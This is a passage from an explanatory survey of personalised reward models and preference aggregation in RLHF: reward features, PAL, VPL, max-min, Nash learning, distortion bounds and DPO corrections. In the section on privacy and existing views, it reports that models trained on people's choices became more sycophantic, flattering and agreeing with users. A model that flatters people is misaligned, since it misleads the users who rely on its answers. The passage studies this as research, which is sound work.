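If the data record who made each comparison, a developer can give each person a short list of numbers instead of a type. The list can be short because ten numbers are enough to describe any combination of ten yes-or-no tastes. Each list is a point in a continuous space, and the population is a distribution over that space, denser where more people have similar tastes. Everyone shares the large network that processes the answers, so a person's own comparisons only have to determine a few numbers.

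### Weights on shared features

In the simplest design, a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a language model to produce several numbers for each answer instead of a single reward. These numbers are the answer's features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and each person has a weight for every feature:

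r(a) = w₁ · f₁(a) + w₂ · f₂(a) + …

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth. The first person has weights of 1 and −0.5, and the second has −0.5 and 1:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Reward for first person | Reward for second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The two people rank the answers in opposite orders. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first picks *a* over *b* 82% of the time and the second does so 18% of the time. A single reward function fitted to an equal number of comparisons from each person would score all three answers the same. Modelling a third person who likes both qualities, but detail more, requires only a new pair of weights, such as 1 and 0.5.

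Training fits the features and every annotator's weights together, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. This is logistic regression, which has no suboptimal local optima.

A comparison provides information about a person's weights only through the difference between the two answers' features. Answer *a* differs from *b* by +1 for detail and −1 for warmth, so a new user who picks *a* probably puts more weight on detail than on warmth. Every pair in the table differs in this same direction, so repeated comparisons among these three answers can't show whether the user likes both qualities or dislikes both. New users therefore need to see pairs that differ in varied ways.

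Barreto and colleagues tested the design on simulated users. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn its own features from these users' choices between answers in UltraFeedback. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given each user's ten choices in their prompts.

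Refitting only the last layer of a shared reward model to each user did no better than using the shared model unchanged. A network trained without information about who gave each preference may therefore not learn the features on which people differ.

The simulated users suited the method because their preferences really were weighted sums and were always consistent. In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the "people" and left out pairs on which fewer than three of them disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons from a new "person", the method matched or beat a shared model in most cases.

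They also prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population. More comparisons from the same annotators reduce this gap up to a point, after which only more annotators help. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. However, one comparison isn't enough to determine a person's weights, so a developer still needs several from each person.

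### Ideal points and prototypes

With a weighted sum, more of a feature is either always better or always worse for a given person. Someone who wants answers of medium length doesn't fit this pattern unless the network happens to learn "medium length" as a feature. The ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, instead gives each person a favourite point, and they prefer whichever answer is closer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply this to reward models. A network maps each answer to a point in a shared space, and

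P(a beats b) = sigmoid(squared distance from b to the ideal point − squared distance from a to it)

A few comparisons aren't enough to find a person's ideal point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. PAL therefore learns a small number, K, of prototypes from everyone's data and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of these prototypes. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

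For example, suppose the space has one dimension, length in hundreds of words, with prototypes at 1 and 6. A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 2.5, or 250 words. Answers of 100, 300 and 600 words have squared distances of 2.25, 0.25 and 12.25 from this ideal, so the person picks the 300-word answer over the 100-word one 88% of the time and almost never picks the longest. The model can't represent a person who wants 800 words, because no weighted average of 1 and 6 reaches 8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for new users whose tastes lie outside the prototypes' range.

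In a second version of PAL, each prototype is a function that maps the prompt to a direction in the shared space. The reward measures how well an answer lines up with the person's weighted average of these directions. This lets the model represent someone who wants detail in a medical answer and brevity in a joke.

In both versions, fitting a reward function to a new user requires estimating only K weights. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version, that the number of comparisons needed to estimate them grows with K and not with the number of dimensions used to represent an answer.

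The main test of PAL used summaries from Reddit TL;DR but replaced people's actual choices with simulated ones, in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of choices correctly, compared with 55.4% for a shared DPO model.

On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model even with a single prototype, and so without personalisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions and monitoring make annotators' choices in such datasets more alike than their tastes are. When they tinted some of the images and simulated two groups, one preferring red and the other blue, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a shared model.

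### A distribution for each person

Reward features and PAL place a person at a single point, however little evidence there is. Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, estimates a distribution over where the person might be. It has three steps:

1. A language model converts each answer the person has compared, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
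2. A second network, the encoder, combines these lists across all of the person's comparisons. Its output is the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a hidden variable, z, which stands for the person's tastes.
3. The reward model takes a value of z drawn from this distribution, along with a new answer, and produces the reward r(a, z).

The encoder and the reward model train together on one loss, where w and l are the winner and loser of a comparison:

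loss = −log sigmoid(r(w, z) − r(l, z)) + KL(person's distribution ‖ population's distribution)

The second term penalizes moving a person's distribution away from a fixed one that represents the whole population. If someone's comparisons provide little information, their distribution therefore stays close to the population's. The model needs no further training for a new user, because the encoder produces their distribution directly from their comparisons.

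A developer can also use the distribution to choose the next comparisons to ask about, picking those expected to reduce the uncertainty about z the most. In simulated robot tasks, this method reached the same performance as random selection with half as many comparisons.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward, so rewards for different values of z can have very different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each reward with the answer's average probability of beating the other answers for that person, which is a Borda count within one person's preferences.

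For the language model tests, the researchers constructed users from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one dataset, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other always chose the more honest one. A second dataset had four users, each always choosing the answer rated higher on a different one of the four qualities. The researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed. With GPT-2 as the language model and a few comparisons from each user, VPL reached 74.8% accuracy with two users and 61.5% with four. A shared model reached 49.8% and 53.5%.

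When two equally common users always disagree, no shared model can score above about 50%. The test therefore shows that VPL can tell the two users apart, but it doesn't measure how much personalisation would help people who mostly agree. It also used the same users as training. VPL still beat the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the users' answers, which is somewhat reassuring because people often waver. When Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce the four-user test, their reward features scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL.

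*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on VPL and gives the hidden variable less influence when a person's comparisons are uninformative. Constructed users are still common in this research. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on the same two- and four-user datasets and on PersonalLLM.

### Tests on real people

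The gains are much smaller when the choices come from real people. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several methods on PRISM and on the original human choices in Reddit TL;DR. They trained on half of the annotators and adapted to the other half, using about three conversations per new person on PRISM and 50 comparisons on Reddit TL;DR. The table shows accuracy on the new people's remaining choices:

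| Method | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training annotator | Reddit TL;DR, 150 per training annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, similar to reward features | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta reward modelling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

Meta reward modelling, the paper's own method, also uses a weighted sum, but it learns starting weights that give good predictions after a single training step on a new person's comparisons. It beats the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on Reddit TL;DR. The paper's headline results are slightly higher because they use a newer language model to represent the answers, which the other methods in the table did not use. The shared model's result on PRISM seems typical, since *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% for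 a shared model on new PRISM participants.

On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of people whose choices it predicted worst, which is below chance. Some of this is random variation. If a model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured more directly how much personal weights help. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, fitted both, then set the deviations to zero. On Community Alignment, another dataset that records who made each choice, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new users, fitting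 a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons brought no gain. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

With so little data per person, LoRe overfitted. In the same study, it correctly fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons on Community Alignment but predicted only 61% of new ones, about 3 percentage points below the general-purpose reward model it started from. The original LoRe paper reported much higher accuracy, but its code had formatted chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

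Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences by adding artificial ones to the data. When they gave two groups of PRISM participants opposite preferences along one direction in the numbers that represent the answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so a faulty fitting procedure is unlikely to explain the null result. But both this study and most of the methods Cai and colleagues tested represent answers with a frozen network from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. If that network discards the features on which people differ, as Barreto and colleagues' results suggest it might, no set of weights can recover them. The test with artificial preferences can't detect this problem because those preferences were defined using the network's own output.

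The PRISM-X experiment avoids it by training the whole language model. Kirk and colleagues trained a pooled model with DPO on all PRISM participants' choices. They trained a personal model in the same way but added ten learned vectors for each participant, built from a weighted combination of shared vectors. The 530 participants who returned talked to both models and to a generic one, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the generic one and the personal model 5.8 points higher than the generic one.

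Personal data thus added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total improvement. Participants liked the personal model's opening response best in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. After longer conversations, the difference in how often they ranked each of these two models first was not statistically significant. A fourth model, prompted with a description of the participant, scored below the generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

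Simulated users would have been a poor substitute for these participants. When given a participant's profile and the transcripts of their conversations with all four models, GPT-4o identified their favourite model 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and using the participants' own ratings would be right 69% of the time.

### Why the gains are small

One explanation is too little data on each person. *Drift* (2025) uses PRISM only for qualitative tests of preference modelling, because at most 50 choices per participant are too few to build a reliable reward model for anyone. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained separately for each user did worse than one trained on everybody when the task was writing product reviews. The small gains on Reddit TL;DR, which has far more comparisons per person than PRISM, fit this explanation, but the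 lack of any gain for Community Alignment's most active participants does not.

The data may also contain little lasting disagreement for personal weights to capture. On Reddit TL;DR, an average of 84% of annotators sided with the majority, but the shared model predicted only 68% of choices. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different subsets of the data, but it suggests that many of the model's errors are on summaries where most people agree. If so, improving the shared model would help more than adding personal weights.

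A third possibility is that prompts already reveal much of what distinguishes people. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which kinds of request. Someone who asks for a quick summary probably wants a short answer, and a pooled model can learn this without information about who is asking.

For a developer with a few dozen comparisons per user, a good shared model is the sensible starting point. Personal weights are worth adding only if they improve predictions of real users' held-out choices. A strong penalty on each person's deviation from the shared weights limits overfitting when data are scarce.

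### Privacy and existing views

A small gain in accuracy also has to be weighed against the privacy risk of keeping a record of each person's tastes. All three designs need only a code that links one person's comparisons, but research datasets often contain many personal details. *Drift* reproduces a PRISM record that lists a participant's age, religion, ethnicity and marital status, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that Community Alignment also has extensive information about its participants. Fitted weights can be sensitive even without these details, since a weight on politically slanted answers may reveal how someone votes. Reward features offer some protection because a new user's weights take little computing power to fit. The fitting could happen on the user's own device, and the comparisons would never have to leave it.

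PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable for a system to learn their preferences directly, such as by asking them to rate answers, than to infer those preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits. On a 100-point scale, the average acceptability scores were 74 for direct methods and 53 for inference.

Personalisation may also reinforce what people believe. If half of all users prefer answers that favour one political party and half prefer answers that favour the other, these preferences cancel out in a single reward function. Personal weights preserve them, so each user gets more answers they already agree with. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that this could create echo chambers and fragment public debate.

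PRISM-X provides some evidence of the underlying tendency. The two models trained on participants' choices were more sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter) than the others, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and people gave sycophantic conversations higher ratings. Kirk and colleagues report the increase in sycophancy for the pooled and personal models together, so it doesn't show that personalisation makes sycophancy worse. The experiment was also too short to show whether anyone's views changed.

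### What should not vary between people

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that personalisation needs limits. In their three-tier framework, national or international rules set the outer limits, model providers can narrow them, and users adapt the model within what remains. A user could then choose a blunt tone or a religious perspective, but could not get instructions for making a weapon. The hard cases are in between, such as a user who consistently prefers answers that repeat a medical myth.

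Reward features could help enforce such limits. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could give these the same weight for everyone and let only the other weights vary, but a false answer could still score higher than a true one. Suppose accuracy has a fixed weight of 3, and a user's comparisons lead to a weight of 4 on agreeing with their opinions. A false answer that agrees with them then scores 4, and a true one that contradicts them scores 3. To prevent this, the developer would also have to cap the weight on agreement or remove false answers before scoring the rest.

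Capping a learned feature is difficult because learned features have no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues show that, in their model, mixing the features and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every reward unchanged. Agreement may therefore be spread across several features, each of which also measures something harmless. Removing unacceptable answers first avoids this problem, but it requires a separate test of what is unacceptable that applies to everyone.

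## Choosing one model for people who disagree

Even a developer who has a good reward function for every user may need one shared model. New users have no history to learn from, and perhaps everyone should get the same answer on matters such as safety or medical fact. To decide how the shared model should behave, the developer needs both a distribution of preferences and an aggregation rule, which combines people's rewards or votes into a single objective.

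### Three rules applied to one population

Suppose 60% of a model's users are specialists and 40% are beginners. They all ask the same question, and the groups value three possible answers as follows:

| Answer | Specialists (60%) | Beginners (40%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Technical with definitions | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

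A developer who maximises average utility would choose the answer with definitions. The max-min rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, selects the plain answer. A third rule, the Nash rule, selects a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time when people vote. Voting theorists call this policy a maximal lottery, and in game theory it is a Nash equilibrium. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with κ = 1, the technical answer gets 54% of the vote against the one with definitions and 59% against the plain one, so the Nash rule always selects the technical answer. Standard RLHF also ranks it first, because it has the highest Borda count.

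A policy can also mix answers. Suppose there are two answers, and 90% of people value the first at 10 and the second at 0, while the other 10% have the opposite values. The average and Nash rules always give the majority's answer. Max-min gives each answer half the time, so both groups get 5 on average. It would do the same if the minority were 1% of the population.

The Nash rule needs only vote shares, while maximising the average requires knowing how strongly each group prefers one answer to another. Max-min also requires comparing the groups' levels of satisfaction to identify the worst-off group.

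### Raising the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the max-min rule into a training method. It first sorts annotators into types and fits a reward model to each. Unlike EM-DPO, it assigns each annotator entirely to the type whose reward model best predicts their choices. It then repeatedly finds the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and uses reinforcement learning to raise that type's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

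In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The case was easy because neither group minded what the other wanted.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating groups of users with different preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. Across three pairs of groups, policies produced by standard training on such unbalanced data beat the starting model 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 56% to 60% for max-min. The majority did at least as well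 under max-min as under standard training.

GPT-4 also judged these answers. Each test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, although the minority gained at least 10 points in all three tests. Much of the gain did not require max-min, since standard RLHF trained on equal amounts of data from both groups reached 52% to 54% by the minority's standards. A developer who knows the groups could therefore start by balancing the data.

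### Whether comparisons show who is worst off

Comparisons reveal only the gaps between rewards. If we add 10 to every reward that beginners give in the example above, they cast the same votes. All three averages rise by 4, so the answer with definitions still has the highest average. But the beginners' reward for every answer is now at least as high as the specialists', so max-min depends only on the specialists' rewards and switches from the plain answer to the technical one. We can't tell from the votes which version of the beginners' rewards is correct.

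Shirali and colleagues generalise this argument. They consider rules that score an answer by combining the types' rewards for it, and they require a rule to rank the answers the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the votes. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement. Max-min and multiplying the rewards together both fail. Shirali and colleagues favour weighting everyone equally, because any other weights need a strong justification.

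The result shows that comparisons can't identify the worst-off group, but that group may still matter. The fairness argument for max-min is that a large group can always outweigh a small one in an average. If beginners were 1% of users, the technical answer would have the highest average and beginners would get nothing from it. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

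*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min amounts to maximising a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights set to make the best achievable average as low as possible. In the example, this gives beginners at least half the weight, although they are only 40% of users. The main disagreement is over who sets the weights, because a developer who uses a weighted average has to choose them openly, while under max-min they depend on reward levels that can't be determined from comparisons.

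One way to keep the egalitarian aim is to minimise the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do for their shared policy. Regret is a group's shortfall from its own best result, so adding a constant to all of the group's rewards doesn't change it. The technical answer leaves beginners with a regret of 6, the plain answer leaves specialists with 4, and the answer with definitions leaves each group with 2, so this method chooses the answer with definitions. The theorem doesn't rule out this method because regret also depends on the rewards for other answers. The drawback is that adding a new favourite for one group can change which answer is chosen.

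The average relies on everyone having the same choice sharpness. If beginners actually chose with κ = 2, a model that assumed κ = 1 would estimate their rewards at twice the true values. The true values would be 0, 2 and 3, and the technical answer would have the highest average. Both rules therefore need information from outside the comparisons, although max-min needs more of it.

### Majority cycles

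The Nash rule avoids these problems because it uses only vote shares. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue for it with an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so RLHF favours red even though three of the five people rank blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, makes RLHF switch to blue. The Nash rule chooses blue with or without green. Red is still a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, so the example supports the Nash rule only for those who think a majority's first choice should win.

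Sometimes the majority has no consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank three answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Two-thirds prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. Whichever answer a reward function scores highest, most people prefer another one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, a reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair exists exactly when there is no such cycle.

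They also estimate that about 6% of random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three answers produce a cycle. If at least three people each rank the answers at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the difference in popularity stays within a fixed limit.

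This is weak evidence about real language models. People don't rank answers at random, and most would agree that a clear answer beats gibberish by far more than any modest limit allows. One cycle among a thousand answers also matters little if it involves only bad answers. But the theorem does show that collecting more data or training a larger reward model can't remove an existing cycle.

When preferences form a cycle, the Nash rule mixes the answers. In the example with equal thirds, it gives each answer a third of the time. If 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a, the mix is 25% a, 50% b and 25% c. Each answer gets half the vote against this mix. For instance, a wins 50% of its comparisons with itself, 60% with b and 30% with c, and the weighted average is 50%.

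Without a cycle or ties, one answer beats all the others. If there is also no KL penalty, the Nash rule always gives that answer. Even with a cycle, the policy mixes answers only if no single answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The Nash rule always gives the fourth answer, so it does not protect minorities in general, and a group of 47% can lose every time.

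### Training without a reward function

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model towards this rule. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which compares two answers and estimates the probability that the first one wins. Each of two policies is then trained to produce answers that beat the other's, while KL penalties keep both near the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method and its variants approximate the maximal lottery.

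Win rates between policies can form a cycle even if everyone ranks the answers the same way. In an example from the original paper, answers are numbered from 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy gives 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second gives 1, 6 or 8, and a third gives 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A developer who tests each new model only against the previous one could therefore report a series of improvements and end up with the original model. If the policy can give any answer, the Nash rule selects the policy that always gives 9.

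### How much average utility voting can lose

The Nash rule isn't designed to maximise average utility, but it can still limit how much is lost. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure a method by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method achieves half the best possible average utility in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same κ.

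If each person makes only one comparison, then even with unlimited people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

At κ = 5, this is about 2.53 (2.5 × 1.0136), so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average.

Suppose 32% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 68% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.2. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 27% of the time, so it gets 50% of the votes overall. Every other pair is also tied, because nobody prefers one of the remaining answers to another. No method can therefore tell from the votes which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.32 and the others' is 0.14. With many answers, a method will almost always pick one of the others and get about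 43% of the highest possible average utility. This share falls towards 39% as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority gets smaller to keep the votes tied.

The loss comes from the shape of the sigmoid. At κ = 5, a small utility gap changes a person's choice probability by 1.25 per unit of utility, but a gap of 1 changes it by 0.49. Per unit of utility, mild preferences can therefore count up to 2.53 times as much as strong ones.

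Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Its policy gets at least half the vote against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, and a policy that ties with a better one can fall behind it only by this factor of 2.53. RLHF compares answers indirectly, through their results against other answers, and the proof of its guarantee incurs the factor twice. Without a KL limit, the guarantees are as follows:

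| κ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's guarantee | Proven guarantee for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% of the best average | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

RLHF's true worst case may be better than the entry in the last column. Gölz and colleagues prove only that RLHF's distortion is always higher than Nash learning's, and at least about twice as high when κ is large.

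These figures are for the worst-case population, and a typical one may lose far less. If we divide the utilities of the specialists and beginners by 10 to fit the 0-to-1 scale, κ becomes 10 and the guarantee is only 20%, but the Nash rule's technical answer achieves 94% of the best average (6 out of 6.4 before rescaling). The percentages also depend on where the utility scale puts zero. If everyone's utilities in the special-answer example were 0.5 higher, the same absolute loss would leave 78% of the best average instead of 43%.

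More comparisons per person don't automatically help. The lower bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely gives an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer. The repeated comparisons that Aiyer and Shao study can recover the ranking by average utility, but a developer who follows that ranking must be willing to choose such an answer.

### When RLHF loses much more

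When the policy can move only so far from the starting model, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ. The problem arises when the comparisons mostly involve answers that the starting model rarely gives. Suppose κ = 5 and 97% of people value answers a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Answer c makes up 99% of the answers in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never gives it, so the policy has to choose between a and b.

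In a direct vote, 71% of people prefer a to b. Both nearly always lose to c, but b beats c 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%. The reward model is trained on few comparisons between a and b, so this small difference leads it to score b higher. The trained policy then gives b, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of a, whose average is 0.19.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. If the compared answers follow the same distribution as the starting model's answers, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor. If the distributions differ, its distortion in a representative case grows in proportion to κ times a bound on the log of the ratio between them. An answer that is 100 times as common in the data as in the model's output has a log ratio of only 4.6, so the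 loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This weakens the case for replacing RLHF with Nash learning, though a constant factor could still matter in practice. It also gives developers a cheaper remedy, collecting comparisons of the starting model's answers instead of reusing votes on another model's.

### A guarantee for each group

A policy can serve a population well overall but serve a group within it badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to models that are given a user's group memberships, for example from account settings. If half of all users value only answer a and the other half value only b, no fixed mix of the two answers can satisfy more than half of users on average, but a policy that is given each user's group can satisfy everyone.

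Training a separate policy for each group fails when groups overlap, because a user may be both a beginner and a Spanish speaker but can get only one answer. Covering every combination of ten groups could take 1,024 policies. The method keeps one mix of answers per group, combines the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. It aims to ensure that, within every group, no fixed mix beats what the members receive.

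With enough data, the result matches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against its own best fixed mix. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

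Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, so the group received about 93% of its best possible average instead of 78%. Choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing answers to millions of prompts, and the paper's other test used ratings generated by a language model. The approach also gives different users different answers, so it doesn't help where everyone should get the same answer.

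### Correcting DPO

A developer who decides to maximise average utility still has to change the training, because DPO estimates the reward gap from the vote share as if everyone had the same gap. Suppose half of people value response a 2 points above response b and the other half value them equally. The average gap is 1, which would give a vote share of 73% for a if everyone had that gap. The actual share is 69%, so DPO fits a gap of only 0.80.

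Shirali and colleagues add a term for how much people vary:

vote share ≈ sigmoid(g) + ½ · sigmoid″(g) · V

Here g is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap between people, and sigmoid″ is the sigmoid's second derivative, a measure of its curvature. In the example, V is 1, and the corrected formula gives an estimated gap of 1.03. The developer estimates V from pairs of labels by the same person, using a second network that learns how often both labels favor a given response.

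A simulation tested the correction with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three equally common types of people, whose favourite answers were ten places apart. Average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO favoured answers near the middle one. With the correction, the policy favoured the outer two, and making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy even closer to the best one.

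The correction is approximate. Shirali and colleagues also give a loss function that finds the best policy exactly if there is enough data, but it requires a vote from every type on every pair. It applies the DPO loss only to pairs on which all the types agree, with the reward gap multiplied by the number of types.

This works because multiplying Bradley-Terry odds adds the reward gaps. Suppose three types have reward gaps of 3, 1 and −1 in favour of a, an average of 1. The probability that all three choose a is 0.95 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.187, and the probability that all three choose b is about 0.009. The ratio is about 20, or e³, where 3 is the sum of the gaps. Unanimous votes therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose gap is three times the average, so the developer can recover the average from them.

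In this example, the types are unanimous only 20% of the time, so the method discards the other 80% of the data. Shirali and colleagues consider loss functions that depend on each pair of answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. They prove that, with more than three types, any such function that finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use all the data by training a reward model for each type, relabelling the pairs using the average of the models' scores and then running DPO, but this takes more training and storage.

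### The Llama test

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with conversations from HH-RLHF. They replaced the human choices with those of three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The standard methods trained on one label per pair from a randomly chosen type. For the new method, the researchers drew votes from all three types repeatedly until they agreed, then used the unanimous choice as the label. The table shows how often each trained model ranked two answers in the same order as the true average reward:

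| Training | One random label | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both gained 4.3 percentage points, but the unanimous labels took many more votes. With gaps like those in the example above, each unanimous label would take about five rounds, or 15 votes. The researchers did not give the standard methods the same number of votes, so part of the gain may come from less noisy labels. Length is also much easier to learn than most of what people disagree about. Choosing between a reward model and DPO made a difference of about 22 points, five times as much as the new labels.

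### Counting votes instead of fitting probabilities

Aouad and colleagues estimate average utility differently, with a method that works on anonymous data if tastes are symmetric around the average. They first show how the standard loss distorts the average. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward weights are an average of individual people's weights in which those who choose less predictably count for more. For example, suppose one person's reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have a standard deviation of 10. The second person should have ten times as much influence on the average, but has only about twice as much. Aouad and colleagues say that people with extremely strong preferences end up with no influence, but their formula implies that influence levels off instead.

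Their sign estimator counts only how many votes the model predicts correctly, so the size of the predicted gap between two answers no longer matters. The best prediction is the more popular answer, whether its vote share is 0.9 or 0.6. Gradient-based training can't use this count directly, because small changes to the model usually leave it unchanged. Training therefore replaces the count with a smooth curve that gets steeper until it is close to a step. The method needs a lot of data. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

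In the simulations with personas based on real people, the standard method's reward weights pointed 63° away from the true average, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced this to 41°, which is still a large error. It also beat mixtures of two, three and five user types, even though they had access to who made each comparison. In the summary of the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Aouad and colleagues also report better predictions on real human feedback. Predicting people's votes more accurately does not show that the method found their average utility, and human comparison data can't confirm that it did.

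If tastes aren't symmetric, the sign estimator learns what majorities prefer, however strongly the minority disagrees. With unlimited data, it would rank the technical answer first in the example of the specialists and beginners, as the Nash rule does. A developer can partly check whether tastes are symmetric by looking for majority cycles. If tastes were symmetric, every majority would agree with the ranking by average utility, so majority preferences couldn't form a cycle. If a cycle persists with many votes per pair, tastes aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator's ranking may not match average utility.

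## How the trained model's answers change

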